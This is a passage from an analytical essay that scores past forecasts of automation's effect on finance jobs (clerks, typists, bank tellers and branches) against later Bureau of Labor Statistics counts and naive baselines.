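| 1996–2006, all industries | Weighted average error | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 1996–2006, occupations | Weighted average error | 15.3% | 16.1% |
| 1996–2006, occupations | Direction right | 66.2% | 67.7% |

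The two evaluations differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers. Wyatt compared the methods on each measure and found that the bureau usually did better, often by about a point. Stekler and Thomas asked whether the gap was large enough to matter. They also found that the naive model identified 13 of the 20 fastest-growing industries, while the bureau identified 12.

Stekler and Thomas could not extend past trends for the 338 detailed occupations, because the definitions of some had changed, so their conclusions rest largely on industries and the labour force. For detailed occupations, they could compare the bureau's projections only with a forecast that assumed constant shares, and the bureau's were slightly more accurate. Wyatt used four naive models for occupations, but only for those that had survived the change of classification and had comparable figures back to 1986. The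 occupations that met the first condition covered only about half of all employment. Occupations with stable definitions may be easier to project than the rest.

The fourth row of the table is the most useful comparison for an auditor. The best naive rule in that row fits a straight line through employment from 1986 to 1996 and extends it for ten years. The bureau's models and analysts improved on that line by less than one percentage point. That small improvement has some use for a government planning training courses, but it gives little reason to trust a consultancy's forecast that nobody has compared with a trend line.

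The bureau's forecasts for finance were somewhat better than this in Wyatt's review. The weighted average error for the six industries in finance, insurance and real estate was 10.0 percent, against 13.9 percent for the naive model. The bureau correctly forecast whether employment would rise or fall in five of the six. The exception was banks and other deposit-takers, which it expected to lose 73,500 jobs but which added 264,500.

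### The projections for 2014 to 2024

BLS did not evaluate its occupational projections to 2008 and 2010 because the categories had changed, and it skipped the projections to 2020 because of the pandemic. Its newest evaluation, last updated in April 2026, covers 2014 to 2024. *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that BLS correctly predicted whether employment would grow or shrink in 86 percent of the 22 major occupational groups. Only four of the groups shrank, so predicting growth for every group would have been right for 82 percent of them.

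The comparison for detailed occupations is fairer, because the naive baseline assumed that each occupation's share of all jobs would stay constant. The bureau's projections were closer than the baseline for 475 occupations and further off for 345. Across all occupations, the bureau's errors in employment shares added up to 19.6 percentage points and the baseline's to 21.1, so the bureau anticipated only about 7 percent of the change in the mix of jobs. It beat the baseline in office and administrative support, business and financial operations, and sales, the three groups that contain most finance occupations.

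The industry results look much better, but the baseline was weak. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* gives 9.17 million jobs in financial activities in 2024. The bureau had projected 8.49 million, an error of 7.4 percent, and the naive model gave 7.27 million, an error of 20.7 percent. The naive model extends a line fitted to the ten years before the base year. Those years included the financial crisis, so the model carried the crisis losses into a decade of recovery. It projected 3.5 million construction jobs for 2024, when the industry had 8.2 million. Anyone scoring finance forecasts from around 2014 should also use the constant-share baseline, and credit a forecaster with skill only if the forecast beats both.

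## Checking the forecasts for back-office computers

In the late 1970s, word processors and small computers began to reach ordinary offices, and researchers in France and the United States predicted that banks and insurers would need far fewer clerks. Some people had predicted the same of the first office computers in the 1960s, but clerical work grew from 12 percent of American jobs in 1950 to almost 20 percent in 1980, according to Hunt and Hunt. The new forecasters therefore had to argue that the next machines would affect jobs differently from the earlier ones.

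### A saving of 30 percent in French banks

The French forecast came from two senior civil servants, who reported to their president in 1978 on linking computers to telephone networks. The English edition of their report, *The Computerization of Society* (Nora and Minc, 1980), estimated that new systems would let banks operate with up to 30 percent fewer staff over ten years, with a similar saving in insurance. Staff would enter data where the transaction took place, on equipment that caught errors, so banks would no longer need the card punchers who prepared data for older computers or the clerks who corrected coding mistakes.

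Nora and Minc wrote that banks would not have to dismiss anyone, because their 30 percent referred to the extra people banks would otherwise have hired to handle growing demand. For example, a bank with 1,000 employees that expects 30 percent more work in ten years would need 1,300 people at its present productivity. With the new system, its 1,000 employees could do the work, and its staff records would show no change.

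The forecast is hard to check because an auditor can look up how many people French banks employed in 1978 and 1988, but not how many they would have employed without the computers. Nora and Minc also made the forecast less clear a few pages later, when they concluded that computers would bring "considerable manpower reductions" in large service organisations within ten years. An auditor should therefore write down two versions of the forecast, one in which bank employment stops growing and one in which it falls.

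Both versions come with conditions. Nora and Minc expected internal red tape, reluctant employees and unions to slow the savings, and they reported that some insurers had already suspended new systems because they feared how staff would react. They thought foreign competition would eventually force these firms to go ahead, but they declined to say how fast. Hunt and Hunt calculated that the falling share of clerks in American finance eliminated the equivalent of 6.9 percent of clerical jobs between 1972 and 1982. A saving of 30 percent would have been more than four times as large, though this is a rough comparison because the American figure comes from a different country and an earlier decade.

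### How Roessner arrived at his numbers

The most detailed forecast for finance came from J. David Roessner and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who studied clerical work in American banking and insurance for the US Department of Labor. Their *Impact of Office Automation on Office Workers* (1984) made forecasts to 2000. Hunt and Hunt describe its method step by step.

Roessner's team of ten first wrote a forecast of office technology, with dates. They then surveyed eight experts from banking and eight from insurance about it in a two-round Delphi exercise, in which experts answer separately and then answer again until their views converge. The resulting forecast included two breakthroughs. Machines that could read text and recognise speech would be in widespread use by 1992, ending most manual data entry. Artificial intelligence would follow, and by 1998 software would be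 able to generate itself.

The team then broke each clerical job into tasks and sorted the tasks into six functions: input, processing, output, database work, communications and monitoring. Typing a letter and keying in data both counted as input. Roessner wanted categories that would still make sense after the machines had changed. The team relied mainly on published sources, with a few interviews and questionnaires, to find out how much time clerks spent on each function.

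Next, the industry experts gave broad estimates of how banks and insurers would organise work in future. The team used these when it estimated the labour savings for about a dozen groups of clerks, by having its members estimate, discuss and estimate again. To predict the workload, it extended past growth in a straight line. The number of clerks followed from a simple formula:

Clerks needed = workload × (1 − labour saving)

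The workload is the number of clerks the industry would need at 1980 productivity. For banks in 2000, that was 2.0 million, and a saving of 58.8 percent reduced it to 824,000.

| Thousands of clerks | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks: workload | 1,100 | 1,326 | 1,551 | 1,781 | 2,001 |
| Banks: labour saving | 0% | 7% | 19% | 37% | 59% |
| Banks: clerks needed | 1,100 | 1,228 | 1,261 | 1,121 | 824 |
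| Insurance: workload | 924 | 1,024 | 1,124 | 1,225 | 1,324 |
| Insurance: labour saving | 0% | 7% | 18% | 36% | 57% |
| Insurance: clerks needed | 924 | 952 | 919 | 780 | 568 |

As a final check, the team compared these results with the industry experts' picture of future jobs and found that the two agreed closely. The check was weaker than it looks because the team had already used the experts' picture to estimate the savings.

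Roessner's forecast of a fall in jobs depends on labor savings speeding up. In the forecast for banks, they grow by about 1.5 percentage points a year in the early 1980s and by 4.4 points a year in the late 1990s. Had they kept growing by 1.5 points a year, they would have reached about 29 percent by 2000, and banks would have needed 1.41 million clerks, 28 percent more than in 1980. The forecast shows a decline instead because Roessner expected speech recognition and artificial intelligence to speed up the savings in the 1990s.

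### What happened to the clerks

The closest comparison for Roessner's forecast is employment in occupations found mainly in banks and insurance companies. The figures below, from Alpert and Auyer, give employment in these occupations across all industries, in thousands, along with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' earlier projections.

| Occupation | 1988 | Projected for 2000 | Actual 2000 | Actual change |
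|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typists and word processors | 985 | 924 | 482 | −51% |
| Statement clerks | 32 | 33 | 16 | −51% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 2,252 | 2,272 | 2,125 | −6% |
| Secretaries, except legal and medical | 2,903 | 3,288 | 2,845 | −2% |
| Insurance policy processing clerks | 171 | 186 | 170 | −1% |
| File clerks | 263 | 290 | 290 | +10% |
| Loan and credit clerks | 151 | 192 | 180 | +20% |
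| Brokerage clerks | 64 | 66 | 86 | +35% |
| Insurance claims clerks | 103 | 115 | 162 | +56% |

The number of tellers, new-accounts clerks, loan clerks and statement clerks (who prepare the account statements banks send to customers) rose 6 percent, from 813,000 in 1988 to 862,000 in 2000. Roessner's forecast for bank clerks falls by about a third over the same years, with the 1988 value estimated by interpolating between his figures for 1985 and 1990.

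The four occupations alone had more workers than the 824,000 Roessner forecast for all bank clerks in 2000, although some of the loan clerks worked for other lenders. The four also exclude secretaries, typists, file clerks, messengers, computer operators and similar staff, who made up about a quarter of bank clerks in 1978, or some 270,000 people at the starting point of his forecast. If half of those jobs survived until 2000, banks had around a million clerks, and his forecast was about 17 percent too low.

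A forecast of no change from 1.1 million would have been more accurate if more than about 100,000 of those 270,000 jobs survived. That seems likely because the number of secretaries across the economy barely changed between 1988 and 2000.

Roessner's forecast for insurance was less accurate. He expected the number of insurance clerks to fall by 39 percent between 1988 and 2000, but the two clerical occupations in the table that deal with insurance policies and claims grew by a combined 21 percent. Those two cover only about a third of the clerks he was counting, but employment in the other occupations would have had to collapse for his total to be right.

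Roessner was also wrong about how evenly the machines would affect different jobs. His team estimated that by 2000 every group of bank clerks would need between 53 and 61 percent less time for the same work. He argued that if automation of one kind of clerical work lagged, suppliers would have a stronger reason to invent something for it. Hunt and Hunt objected that past changes had been very uneven. In the 1970s the share of bank jobs held by telephone operators had dropped by 60 percent, while the share held by computer operators had more than doubled. The later record supports them, as typists fell by half and claims clerks rose by half.

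Roessner's date for the breakthroughs was 1998, but software that could write usable software arrived more than twenty years later. He also expected the number of bank clerks to start falling around 1990, but the number of tellers, the largest group of clerks, fell mainly after 2007.

### Leontief and Duchin's model of the whole economy

Wassily Leontief had won a Nobel prize for developing input–output analysis, the method that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses in its industry projections. He and Faye Duchin, both at New York University, used it in *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963–2000* to estimate what computers would do to jobs across the American economy. In simplified form, the calculation has two steps:

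x = (I − A)⁻¹ d

Jobs in occupation k = sum over industries of (l × x)

Here d is the quantity of goods and services that final buyers want from each industry, and A is a table of what each industry must buy from the others to produce one unit. I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first line converts d into x, the total output of each industry, including what it supplies to other industries. In the second line, l is the number of workers in occupation k that an industry needs per unit of output. Leontief and Duchin's full version also made investment depend on each industry's growth rate, so a bank buying computers created work for computer makers.

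Technology enters when the researcher changes the numbers in A and l. For typists, Leontief and Duchin assumed that a word processor would save 80 percent of the time, that it would affect all of a typist's work, and that 70 percent of typists would have one by 1990. If an industry needs ten typists per unit of output, it then needs

10 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 4.4

The forecast assumed that 24 percent of secretaries typed full time and that the others spent a fifth of their time typing, which meant that typing took up 39 percent of all secretarial time. It projected that word processors would cut the number of secretaries needed per unit of output by about 22 percent, and that networks linking office machines would reduce it further.

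Hunt and Hunt traced the 80 percent figure to a short, unsigned article in a trade journal. That figure was about five times as optimistic as the other evidence Leontief and Duchin cited, which reported savings of up to 50 percent at a Wall Street law firm and 20 percent at a research organisation. Leontief and Duchin also assumed that word processors would create no lasting extra work, although people tend to ask for more drafts when documents are easy to change.

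To isolate the effect of computers, Leontief and Duchin allowed no other technology to raise productivity. Computers did little for farming, so the model projected 46 percent more farmers and farm workers in 1995 than in 1982. But between 1984 and 1995 the number of farmers fell by 6 percent and the number of farm workers by 31 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The first three of their four scenarios needed more workers than the country was likely to have. The fourth lowered demand until there were just enough people to fill the jobs, and Hunt and Hunt used its results.

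Clerical jobs fell from 18.03 million in 1982 to 17.79 million in 1995, or 1.4 percent, while all jobs grew by 34 percent. If clerks had kept their share of all jobs, their number would have risen by 6.1 million, so the model had about 6.4 million fewer clerical jobs than that. Most of the fall came from secretaries and from office machine operators, whose number dropped by 72 percent. The number of cashiers, whose jobs Leontief and Duchin expected computers to affect little, grew by 39 percent.

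### Checking Leontief and Duchin

The government had begun to class cashiers as sales workers, so the forecast clerical total has to exclude them to be comparable with later counts. Without cashiers, Leontief and Duchin's forecast was a 5 percent fall in clerical jobs between 1982 and 1995. Clerical jobs actually rose by 20.5 percent between 1984 and 1995, so the forecast missed by about 26 percentage points. In the mid-1980s the Bureau of Labor Statistics was projecting 15 percent growth for all jobs, and a forecast that clerical jobs would grow at the same rate would have missed by about 5 or 6 points.

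The forecast for office machine operators was also wrong. Between 1984 and 1995, the number of computer operators rose by 11 percent, the number of data entry keyers by 12 percent, and the number of people running duplicating and mailing machines by about half.

Leontief and Duchin came much closer on secretaries. They forecast a 7 percent fall by 1995 in a category that, judging by its size, included typists. The number of secretaries and typists grew by about 2 percent between 1984 and 1995, from 3.97 million to 4.07 million. It then fell to 3.85 million by 2000, so the decline they predicted had begun roughly five years late.

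For typists alone, their much-criticised assumption produced a more accurate forecast than the official projections. If typing work had grown by 34 percent, the same rate as all jobs in their model, and each unit of that work had needed 56 percent less labour, the number of typists would have fallen by about 41 percent by 1995. The actual fall was 28 percent between 1984 and 1995, and 51 percent between 1988 and 2000.

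The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected a rise of 16 percent from 1982 to 1995, then a rise of 3.5 percent from 1984 to 1995, and then a fall of 6 percent from 1988 to 2000. Both revisions were in the right direction but too small.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also overestimated growth in secretarial jobs. It expected the number of secretaries outside legal and medical offices to grow by 385,000 between 1988 and 2000, which would have put them among the occupations adding the most jobs, but the number fell by 59,000. The bureau's *Evaluating 1988–2000 employment projections* (2004) attributes the loss to office technology that made secretaries more productive and led managers to do more routine office work themselves. Leontief and Duchin had allowed for the first effect but not the second, because they were estimating how much faster a typist would type, not how much typing managers would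 take over.

### Extending the trend

Matthew Drennan of Columbia University took a simpler approach in 1983. He studied six industries that employed many clerks: banking, credit agencies, securities, insurance, business services and miscellaneous services. He assumed that after the recession of the early 1980s each would grow as fast as it had between 1969 and 1979, and that the mix of occupations would keep changing as it had between 1970 and 1978.

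Clerks' share of jobs in these six industries fell from 43 percent in 1970 to 40 percent in 1978, and Drennan projected that it would fall to 37 percent by 1990. He still expected the number of clerical jobs to rise by 34 percent, from 3.09 million to 4.15 million, while all jobs in the industries rose by 45 percent. In a second projection, he added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth to allow for faster automation, and clerical jobs rose by only 25 percent.

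The clerk counts available for 1995 and 2000 cover the whole economy, so they are useful for checking Drennan's pattern but not his totals. The pattern held, as the number of clerks rose while their share of all jobs fell. Between 1988 and 2000, American clerical jobs grew by 15.8 percent and all jobs by 21.7 percent.

Extending a trend also carries forward any mistakes in it. Drennan expected desktop computers to sharply slow growth in the number of managers, because executives would be able to communicate and look up data themselves. Hunt and Hunt pointed out that his extrapolation was inconsistent with this, since it still gave 49 percent more managers by 1990. They also objected to the second version, in which productivity grows faster but prices and sales do not change in response.

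Computer operators were the fastest-growing clerical occupation between 1950 and 1980, and the bureau expected their number to rise by a further 76 percent between 1982 and 1995. Instead, their number peaked, and fell by 12 percent between 1988 and 2000. Forecasters would have missed this if they had extended the trend of the 1970s or assumed that more computers must need more operators.

### What Hunt and Hunt predicted themselves

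Hunt and Hunt, economists at the W.E. Upjohn Institute in Michigan, complained that the forecasters had accounted for automation's effect on supply but not on demand. Leontief and Duchin used the bureau's forecast of demand, and Roessner extended past demand in a straight line. If office work became as cheap as the forecasters expected, banks and insurers would probably cut prices, sell more and invent new products.

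Hunt and Hunt also thought the forecasters had overlooked the costs of training, maintenance and breakdowns, and the growing amount of information processing that each product needed. They wrote that "somehow the employment apocalypse is always just ahead," and doubted that anyone could forecast occupations more than ten years in advance.

They also made their own predictions for roughly the next decade, so 1984 to 1995 is the fairest period for testing those predictions. The later period shows how accurate they remained.

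| Hunt and Hunt's prediction | 1984 to 1995 | 1988 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| All clerical jobs: average growth or slightly below | +20.5% (all jobs +21.8%) | +15.8% (all jobs +21.7%) |
| Back-office jobs: well below average | Bookkeeping clerks +10%, file clerks +31% | Bookkeeping clerks −6%, file clerks +10% |
| Secretaries: average or below, but rising | +12% | 0% (3.37 million in both years) |
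| Clerks who run computers: strong growth | Computer operators +11% | Computer operators −12% |
| Clerks who deal with customers: average or better | Bill collectors +131%, new-accounts clerks +28% | Bill collectors +122%, new-accounts clerks +3% |

Over ten years, the forecasts were largely accurate. The one for clerical work as a whole was almost exactly right, and the one for secretaries was also right. File clerks did better than forecast, and computer operators did much worse.

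Their success is weaker evidence of insight into technology than it might seem, because "average or slightly below" is very close to the constant-share baseline. Their relative error was lower than Roessner's and than Leontief and Duchin's mainly because they stayed near that baseline. They also did not foresee the collapse in typing, although their own figures showed that the number of typists had already fallen by 23 percent in the 1970s, and they rejected the one assumption that would have pointed to it.

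They were right to limit their forecast to about ten years. They said the number of secretaries would definitely increase, and it rose from 3.05 million in 1984 to 3.40 million in 1995. By 2000 it had slipped to 3.37 million.

### Which declines came, and when

Forecasters correctly predicted the decline in typists and roughly when it would happen. The number of secretaries had only begun to decline slightly by 2000. The number of bookkeeping clerks rose from 2.02 million in 1984 to 2.22 million in 1995, then fell to 2.13 million in 2000, well after banks and other firms had put their accounts on computers. Officials projected a further fall from 2016 to 2026.

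Among clerks who record, check and file information, some occupations shrank and others grew. The number of statement clerks halved between 1988 and 2000, but the bureau had expected it to stay the same. The number of brokerage clerks rose 35 percent, while the bureau had projected 3 percent. Share trading grew a great deal in the 1990s, which probably outweighed any labor computers saved per trade, though this cannot be confirmed from the job counts alone.

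Loan clerks are the clearest case of a predicted decline that did not happen. Their number grew from 151,000 in 1988 to 180,000 in 2000. In 2025 lenders employed 132,850 loan interviewers and clerks, and if 86 percent of the occupation works in finance and insurance, the total across all industries was at least 154,000. The category has changed a little since 1988, but after 37 years of new software the United States seems to have roughly as many loan clerks as it did then, although overall employment has grown. Roessner expected clerks like these to need less than half as much time per application by 2000, and he may have been right if the number of applications more than doubled.

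Among these occupations, jobs declined soonest where machines took over nearly all of the work. Typists mostly typed, and statement clerks mostly prepared statements. Loan clerks also interview applicants and chase missing documents, which the software of the 1980s and 1990s did not do. This explanation fits the counts, but it was found afterwards, and file clerks are an exception. Their number rose by 10 percent even though computers could take over much of their work.

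### Did spreadsheets replace bookkeepers with accountants?

According to a popular story, spreadsheets (programs that recalculate a whole table when one number changes) eliminated bookkeeping jobs but created even more jobs for accountants. The reasoning is sensible, since bookkeepers used to recalculate ledgers by hand and each "what if?" question took hours to answer. Once the answer took seconds, clients asked more questions, and accountants had more to advise on.

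Between 1988 and 2000, the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks fell by 127,000, while the number of accountants and auditors rose by 126,000, from 963,000 to 1,089,000, according to Alpert and Auyer. But the number of accountants and auditors grew only 13 percent while all jobs grew 22 percent, so both occupations shrank as a share of all jobs. Had each kept its 1988 share, there would have been about 1,172,000 accountants and auditors in 2000, or 83,000 more than there were, and about 617,000 more bookkeeping clerks.

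The timing also fits poorly with the idea that spreadsheets quickly replaced bookkeepers with accountants. Spreadsheets went on sale in 1979 and were common in offices by the mid-1980s. Between 1984 and 1995, each occupation grew by almost exactly 10 percent, although the bureau had projected growth of 35 percent for accountants. The two diverged only later, when accounting packages and other office software had also spread, so nobody can use these counts to isolate the spreadsheet's effect.

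It is true that the number of bookkeepers fell and the number of accountants rose, so the work shifted towards people with more training. But the figures do not show that spreadsheets created accounting jobs on balance. A growing economy with more businesses, tax returns and audits would have needed more accountants anyway, and the country ended up with fewer accountants than that growth alone would suggest. The counts also cover every industry, and a bank's accounts department may have changed differently from a small shop that replaced a part-time bookkeeper with a spreadsheet.

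## Checking the forecasts for cash machines, bank tellers and branches

In the 1970s, bank tellers spent much of their day paying out money and taking deposits, which cash machines also do. The forecast that automation would cut teller jobs should therefore have been the most likely in finance to come true. It is also one of the easiest to check, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics has projected teller jobs repeatedly since the early 1980s. Forecasts for branches, where nearly all tellers work, are rarer and came mostly from consultants.

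### Three forecasts for 1995

In *Occupational employment projections through 1995*, Bureau of Labor Statistics economists Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein (1983) expected the number of bank tellers to grow from 539,000 in 1982 to 693,000 in 1995. The bureau later counted 545,000 tellers in 1995, so their forecast looks 27 percent too high. But the 539,000 included 67,000 people who opened new accounts for customers, and the later count put those people in a separate occupation.

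The economists expected the number of tellers to grow from 471,000 to 613,000, a forecast 12 percent above the eventual count. They expected 693,000 tellers and new-accounts clerks combined, only 6 percent above the 656,000 the bureau counted. Both comparisons are fair, but the combined forecast was closer because the economists expected too many tellers and 28 percent too few new-accounts clerks, and these errors partly cancelled out.

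Two years later the bureau cut its forecast. Silvestri and Lukasiewicz (1985), in *Occupational employment projections*, expected computerised office equipment to slow the growth of clerical work, and the bureau now projected that the number of tellers would rise from 497,000 in 1984 to 522,000 in 1995. This was growth of 5 percent, against 15 percent for all jobs, whereas the 1983 projections had been 30 percent for tellers and 25 percent for all jobs. The number of tellers actually grew by 10 percent, so the 1985 forecast of that number was 4 percent too low.

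The bureau also published low and high versions of each projection. The 1983 versions ranged from 607,000 to 622,000 tellers, and the actual number was 62,000 below the low one. Silvestri and Lukasiewicz warned in 1985 against treating the gap between the versions as the range of possible outcomes. The versions differed only in their assumptions about the economy and all used the same staffing ratios. The narrow 1983 range was therefore a poor measure of confidence, because the main uncertainty was how machines would affect those ratios.

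Leontief and Duchin used a model of the whole economy in which computers reduced clerical work. They projected 404,000 tellers for 1995, which was 26 percent too low if they meant tellers alone and 38 percent too low if they also counted new-accounts clerks. Their forecast for typists was closer than the bureau's, but their forecast for tellers was much further off, although cash machines were spreading as fast as word processors.

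The belief that machines had already cut teller jobs was common enough to be printed as fact. *Moths to the Flame*, an online book about computers, puts the loss at almost 180,000 tellers between 1983 and 1993, over a third of the total. The bureau counted 497,000 tellers in 1984 and 545,000 in 1995, which rules out such a loss unless banks replaced all of those tellers within two years.

### The forecasts after 1995

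The table scores the forecasts that have both a starting figure and an outcome. Job figures are in thousands, and the 1982 row excludes new-accounts clerks. The baseline for relative error is the constant-share rule, applied to the bureau's projection for all jobs. For 2014 to 2024, the baseline is no change in jobs, a choice that favors the baseline over the forecast.

| Forecast | Start | Projected | Counted | Percent error | Relative error |
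|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, 1982–1995 | 471 | 613 | 545 | +12% | 1.5 |
| Leontief and Duchin, 1982–1995 | – | 404 | 545 | −26% | – |
| BLS, 1984–1995 | 497 | 522 | 545 | −4% | 0.9 |
| BLS, 1996–2006 | 545 | 550 | 608 | −10% | 4.4 |
| BLS, 2006–2016 | 608 | 689 | 503 | +37% | 1.1 |
| BLS, 2014–2024 | 520 | 480 | 347 | +38% | 0.8 |
| BLS, 2016–2026 | 503 | 461 | 339 (in 2025) | +36% so far | – |
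| BLS, 2025–2035 | 339 | 295 | – | – | – |

The 2024 count of 347,400 is the bureau's figure as reported by New Bearings, a website that collects job projections. The starting figures come from several editions of the bureau's data, and the classifications changed between editions, so differences of a few percent mean little.

Some forecasts for years up to 2006 were too high and others too low. The forecasts for later years were all too high, by more than a third. The bureau beat the baseline in only two of the five projections that can be compared with it, and narrowly in one of those.

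The table omits two projections because their starting figures are missing, and they make the record look worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations losing the largest number of jobs, projected 1998-2008* lists a loss of 31,000 teller jobs. The bureau's next list, *Employment decline in selected occupations, projected 2000-10*, shows a loss of 59,000. The bureau counted 560,000 tellers in 2010, so the second projection could be right only if there were about 619,000 in 2000, which is more than the bureau counted even in 2006. The first is almost certainly wrong too, since teller jobs rose by 11 percent between 1996 and 2006.

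The Bureau of Labor Statistics twice forecast a decline while the number of tellers was holding up or growing. It then switched to forecasting growth at about the time the decline began. For 2006 to 2016 it projected 13 percent growth, because banks were opening branches in supermarkets and shopping malls and keeping them open in the evenings and at weekends. On the same page, it wrote that telephone and internet banking would reduce the need for tellers "in the long run". It correctly identified the cause of the decline but did not say when the decline would happen.

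A later projection repeated the pattern. For 2010 to 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics said that online and mobile banking threatened teller jobs and that some areas already had an abundance of banks. It still projected that teller jobs would rise 1 percent, to 567,300, but by 2016 there were 503,000.

Starting with its 2014 to 2024 projection, the bureau expected the number of tellers to fall, and it fell faster than projected. In 2017 the bureau forecast a fall of about 8 percent by 2026. Bankrate (2019) pointed out that the number had already fallen by slightly more than 8 percent one year after that forecast. The bureau then projected a fall of 12 percent for 2018 to 2028 and 17 percent for 2020 to 2030.

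The bureau currently projects 294,500 tellers in 2035, 13 percent fewer than the 339,200 in 2025, which is a fall of about 1.4 percent a year. Between 2016 and 2025 the number fell by about 4.3 percent a year, and at that rate there would be roughly 220,000 tellers in 2035. If the current projection is 37 percent too high, which was the bureau's recent error, there would be about 215,000.

That agreement is limited evidence because the three large overestimates cover overlapping years and are closer to one error than to three. The decline may also have slowed. In the household survey figures published by FRED, the number of full-time tellers rose from 163,000 in 2023 to 173,000 in 2024 and 183,000 in 2025. The survey's sample is small and the rise could be partly noise, but it is still a reason not to extend the steep decline of the pandemic years for another decade.

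### Consultants and the end of the branch

In 1992 Andersen Consulting and the Bank Administration Institute, an industry body, published a survey of 250 banks, along with other financial firms and officials. The Minneapolis Fed's *Banking 2000* (1992) reported that the respondents expected the number of branches of all kinds to fall from about 100,000 to 90,000 by 2000. They thought nearly all the closures would come at thrifts, the savings institutions that had lost money heavily in the 1980s, and that banks would keep their 60,000 outlets. Andersen thought the respondents had overlooked how many branches would overlap after large mergers, and said it would not be surprised by a cut of as much as 20 percent.

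Three years later the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche went much further. It predicted that half of all branches would close over ten years and that as many as 450,000 bank jobs would be lost in five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Predicts 50% Reduction in Branches*.

| Forecast | Expected change in branches | By |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents to Andersen's survey, 1992 | Down 10% | 2000 |
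| Andersen Consulting, 1992 | Down as much as 20% | 2000 |
| Bank Administration Institute and First Manhattan, 1994 | Down 20% | About 2000 |
| Deloitte & Touche, 1995 | Down 50% | 2005 |

Every forecaster except the survey's respondents had the direction wrong for bank branches. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, a summary by Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan of their research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that the number of branches rose sharply until 2010, when it passed 90,000. Their count, from the federal deposit insurer, probably covers fewer kinds of institution than Andersen's 100,000, so the two totals are not comparable. The survey's respondents, the only one of the four sources who ran branches, came closest on banks because they expected no change, and they may well have been right about thrifts.

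Deloitte's forecast is hard to state exactly because newspapers reported it differently. American Banker's *Deregulation, Automation Will Halve Retail Branches Within Decade* described a study of banking worldwide and said "tens of thousands of jobs" were at risk over five to ten years. American Banker's later article, *50% Fewer Branches?*, described a loss of hundreds of thousands of employees over the same period. The Los Angeles Times gave five years for the job losses and ten years for the branch closures.

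Deloitte estimated that 840,000 of 2.8 million American bank employees worked in branches. A loss of 450,000 jobs would be 16 percent of all bank employees but 54 percent of branch staff. If the losses had fallen mainly in branches, banks would have had to cut more than half of their branch staff in five years while taking ten years to close half of their branches. Nothing close to that loss occurred. The number of tellers and new-accounts clerks rose from about 656,000 in 1995 to about 666,000 in 2000, and banks and other deposit-takers added 264,500 jobs between 1996 and 2006.

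Deloitte assumed, based on someone else's forecast, that the share of consumer transactions taking place in branches would fall from 40 percent in 1993 to 23 percent in 2000. Even if that was right, it would not by itself have meant fewer branch visits. If customers made 100 transactions in 1993 and 174 in 2000, about 40 would have taken place in a branch in each year. Transactions were growing quickly at the time. Cash machines alone handled 3.5 billion in 1985 and 10 billion in 1995, according to *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (Craig, 1997), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland.

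Several people told American Banker in 1995 that the forecast was too strong. Stuart Feldstein, who ran a research firm, agreed with its direction and thought the fall "might get close" to half. A lawyer pointed to the Community Reinvestment Act, a federal law that presses banks to serve poorer neighbourhoods, and doubted that politicians would let banks close so many offices. The American Bankers Association, the industry's largest trade body, called the forecast ambitious and expected banks to move into grocery and retail stores instead. The association had an interest in calming its members' staff and customers, but its prediction was the best of these, because the bureau later used the same trend to explain the growth in teller jobs.

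Frank Woosley of Deloitte stood by the forecast. He complained that retail bankers "think getting people into the store is best", and advised them to spend their money elsewhere. Banks kept opening branches for another fifteen years. Woosley may have been right about what banks should do, but he mistakenly treated that as a forecast.

The number of branches started to fall after 2010 and was down by roughly 20,000, or about a fifth, by 2023, so the forecast could be defended as having come true late. Andersen had thought a fall of that size possible by 2000, but it came more than twenty years after that date and from a higher peak. Deloitte's forecast that half of branches would close had still not come true after 28 years.

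Craig wrote that some analysts in 1997 were predicting a further 20 percent cut in bank jobs by the end of the next decade. They had better evidence than Deloitte, because banking employment had already fallen more than 6 percent from its 1989 peak of 1.5 million. They predicted that the decline would continue, but it ended soon afterward.

### Bessen's explanation

The best-known explanation for why cash machines did not reduce teller jobs comes from the economist James Bessen. He argues that because the machines handled withdrawals, banks could run each branch with fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper, so banks opened more of them. He also argues that the remaining tellers spent less time handling cash and more time solving customers' problems and selling them products.

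The economist David Autor has put numbers on the first part. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, quotes Autor's account, in which the average branch had more than a third fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988, while the number of urban branches had risen by more than 40 percent. The number of tellers is the number of branches multiplied by the average number of tellers in each, so the effect of the two changes is easy to work out:

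(1 − 1/3) × 1.4 ≈ 0.93

On these figures, the number of tellers in urban branches fell by about 7 percent. With a third fewer tellers per branch, the number of branches would have had to rise by 50 percent to keep the total steady. Oks also reports that tellers per branch fell from an average of 21 to about 13, a drop of 38 percent, which would have required 62 percent more branches.

Yet the number of tellers did not fall. It was 497,000 in 1984 and 545,000 in 1995, and *Bank Teller*, an encyclopedia entry citing the bureau, gives 558,000 for 2004. The likely explanation is that Autor's figures cover only part of the industry, since rural branches and credit unions also employ tellers. His figures are also minimums. Growth in branches above 40 percent would help explain the total, but a fall in tellers per branch of more than a third would make it harder to explain.

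The figure of 13 tellers cannot be typical of American branches. In 2010 there were 560,000 tellers and a little over 90,000 branches, or about six tellers per branch. The figures of 21 and 13 must come from large city branches, and writers who repeat them as averages for all banks overstate the number of tellers per branch by a factor of about two.

The evidence for the second part of Bessen's account is less precise but fairly consistent. In its projections for 2006 to 2016, the Bureau of Labor Statistics described banks training tellers to spot customers who might want other products and to do some of the work of customer service staff. Wyatt's figures show that the number of new-accounts clerks fell between 1996 and 2006 while the number of tellers rose, as one would expect if tellers took over some of the work of opening accounts. If so, part of the growth in teller jobs was a shift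 from a related occupation.

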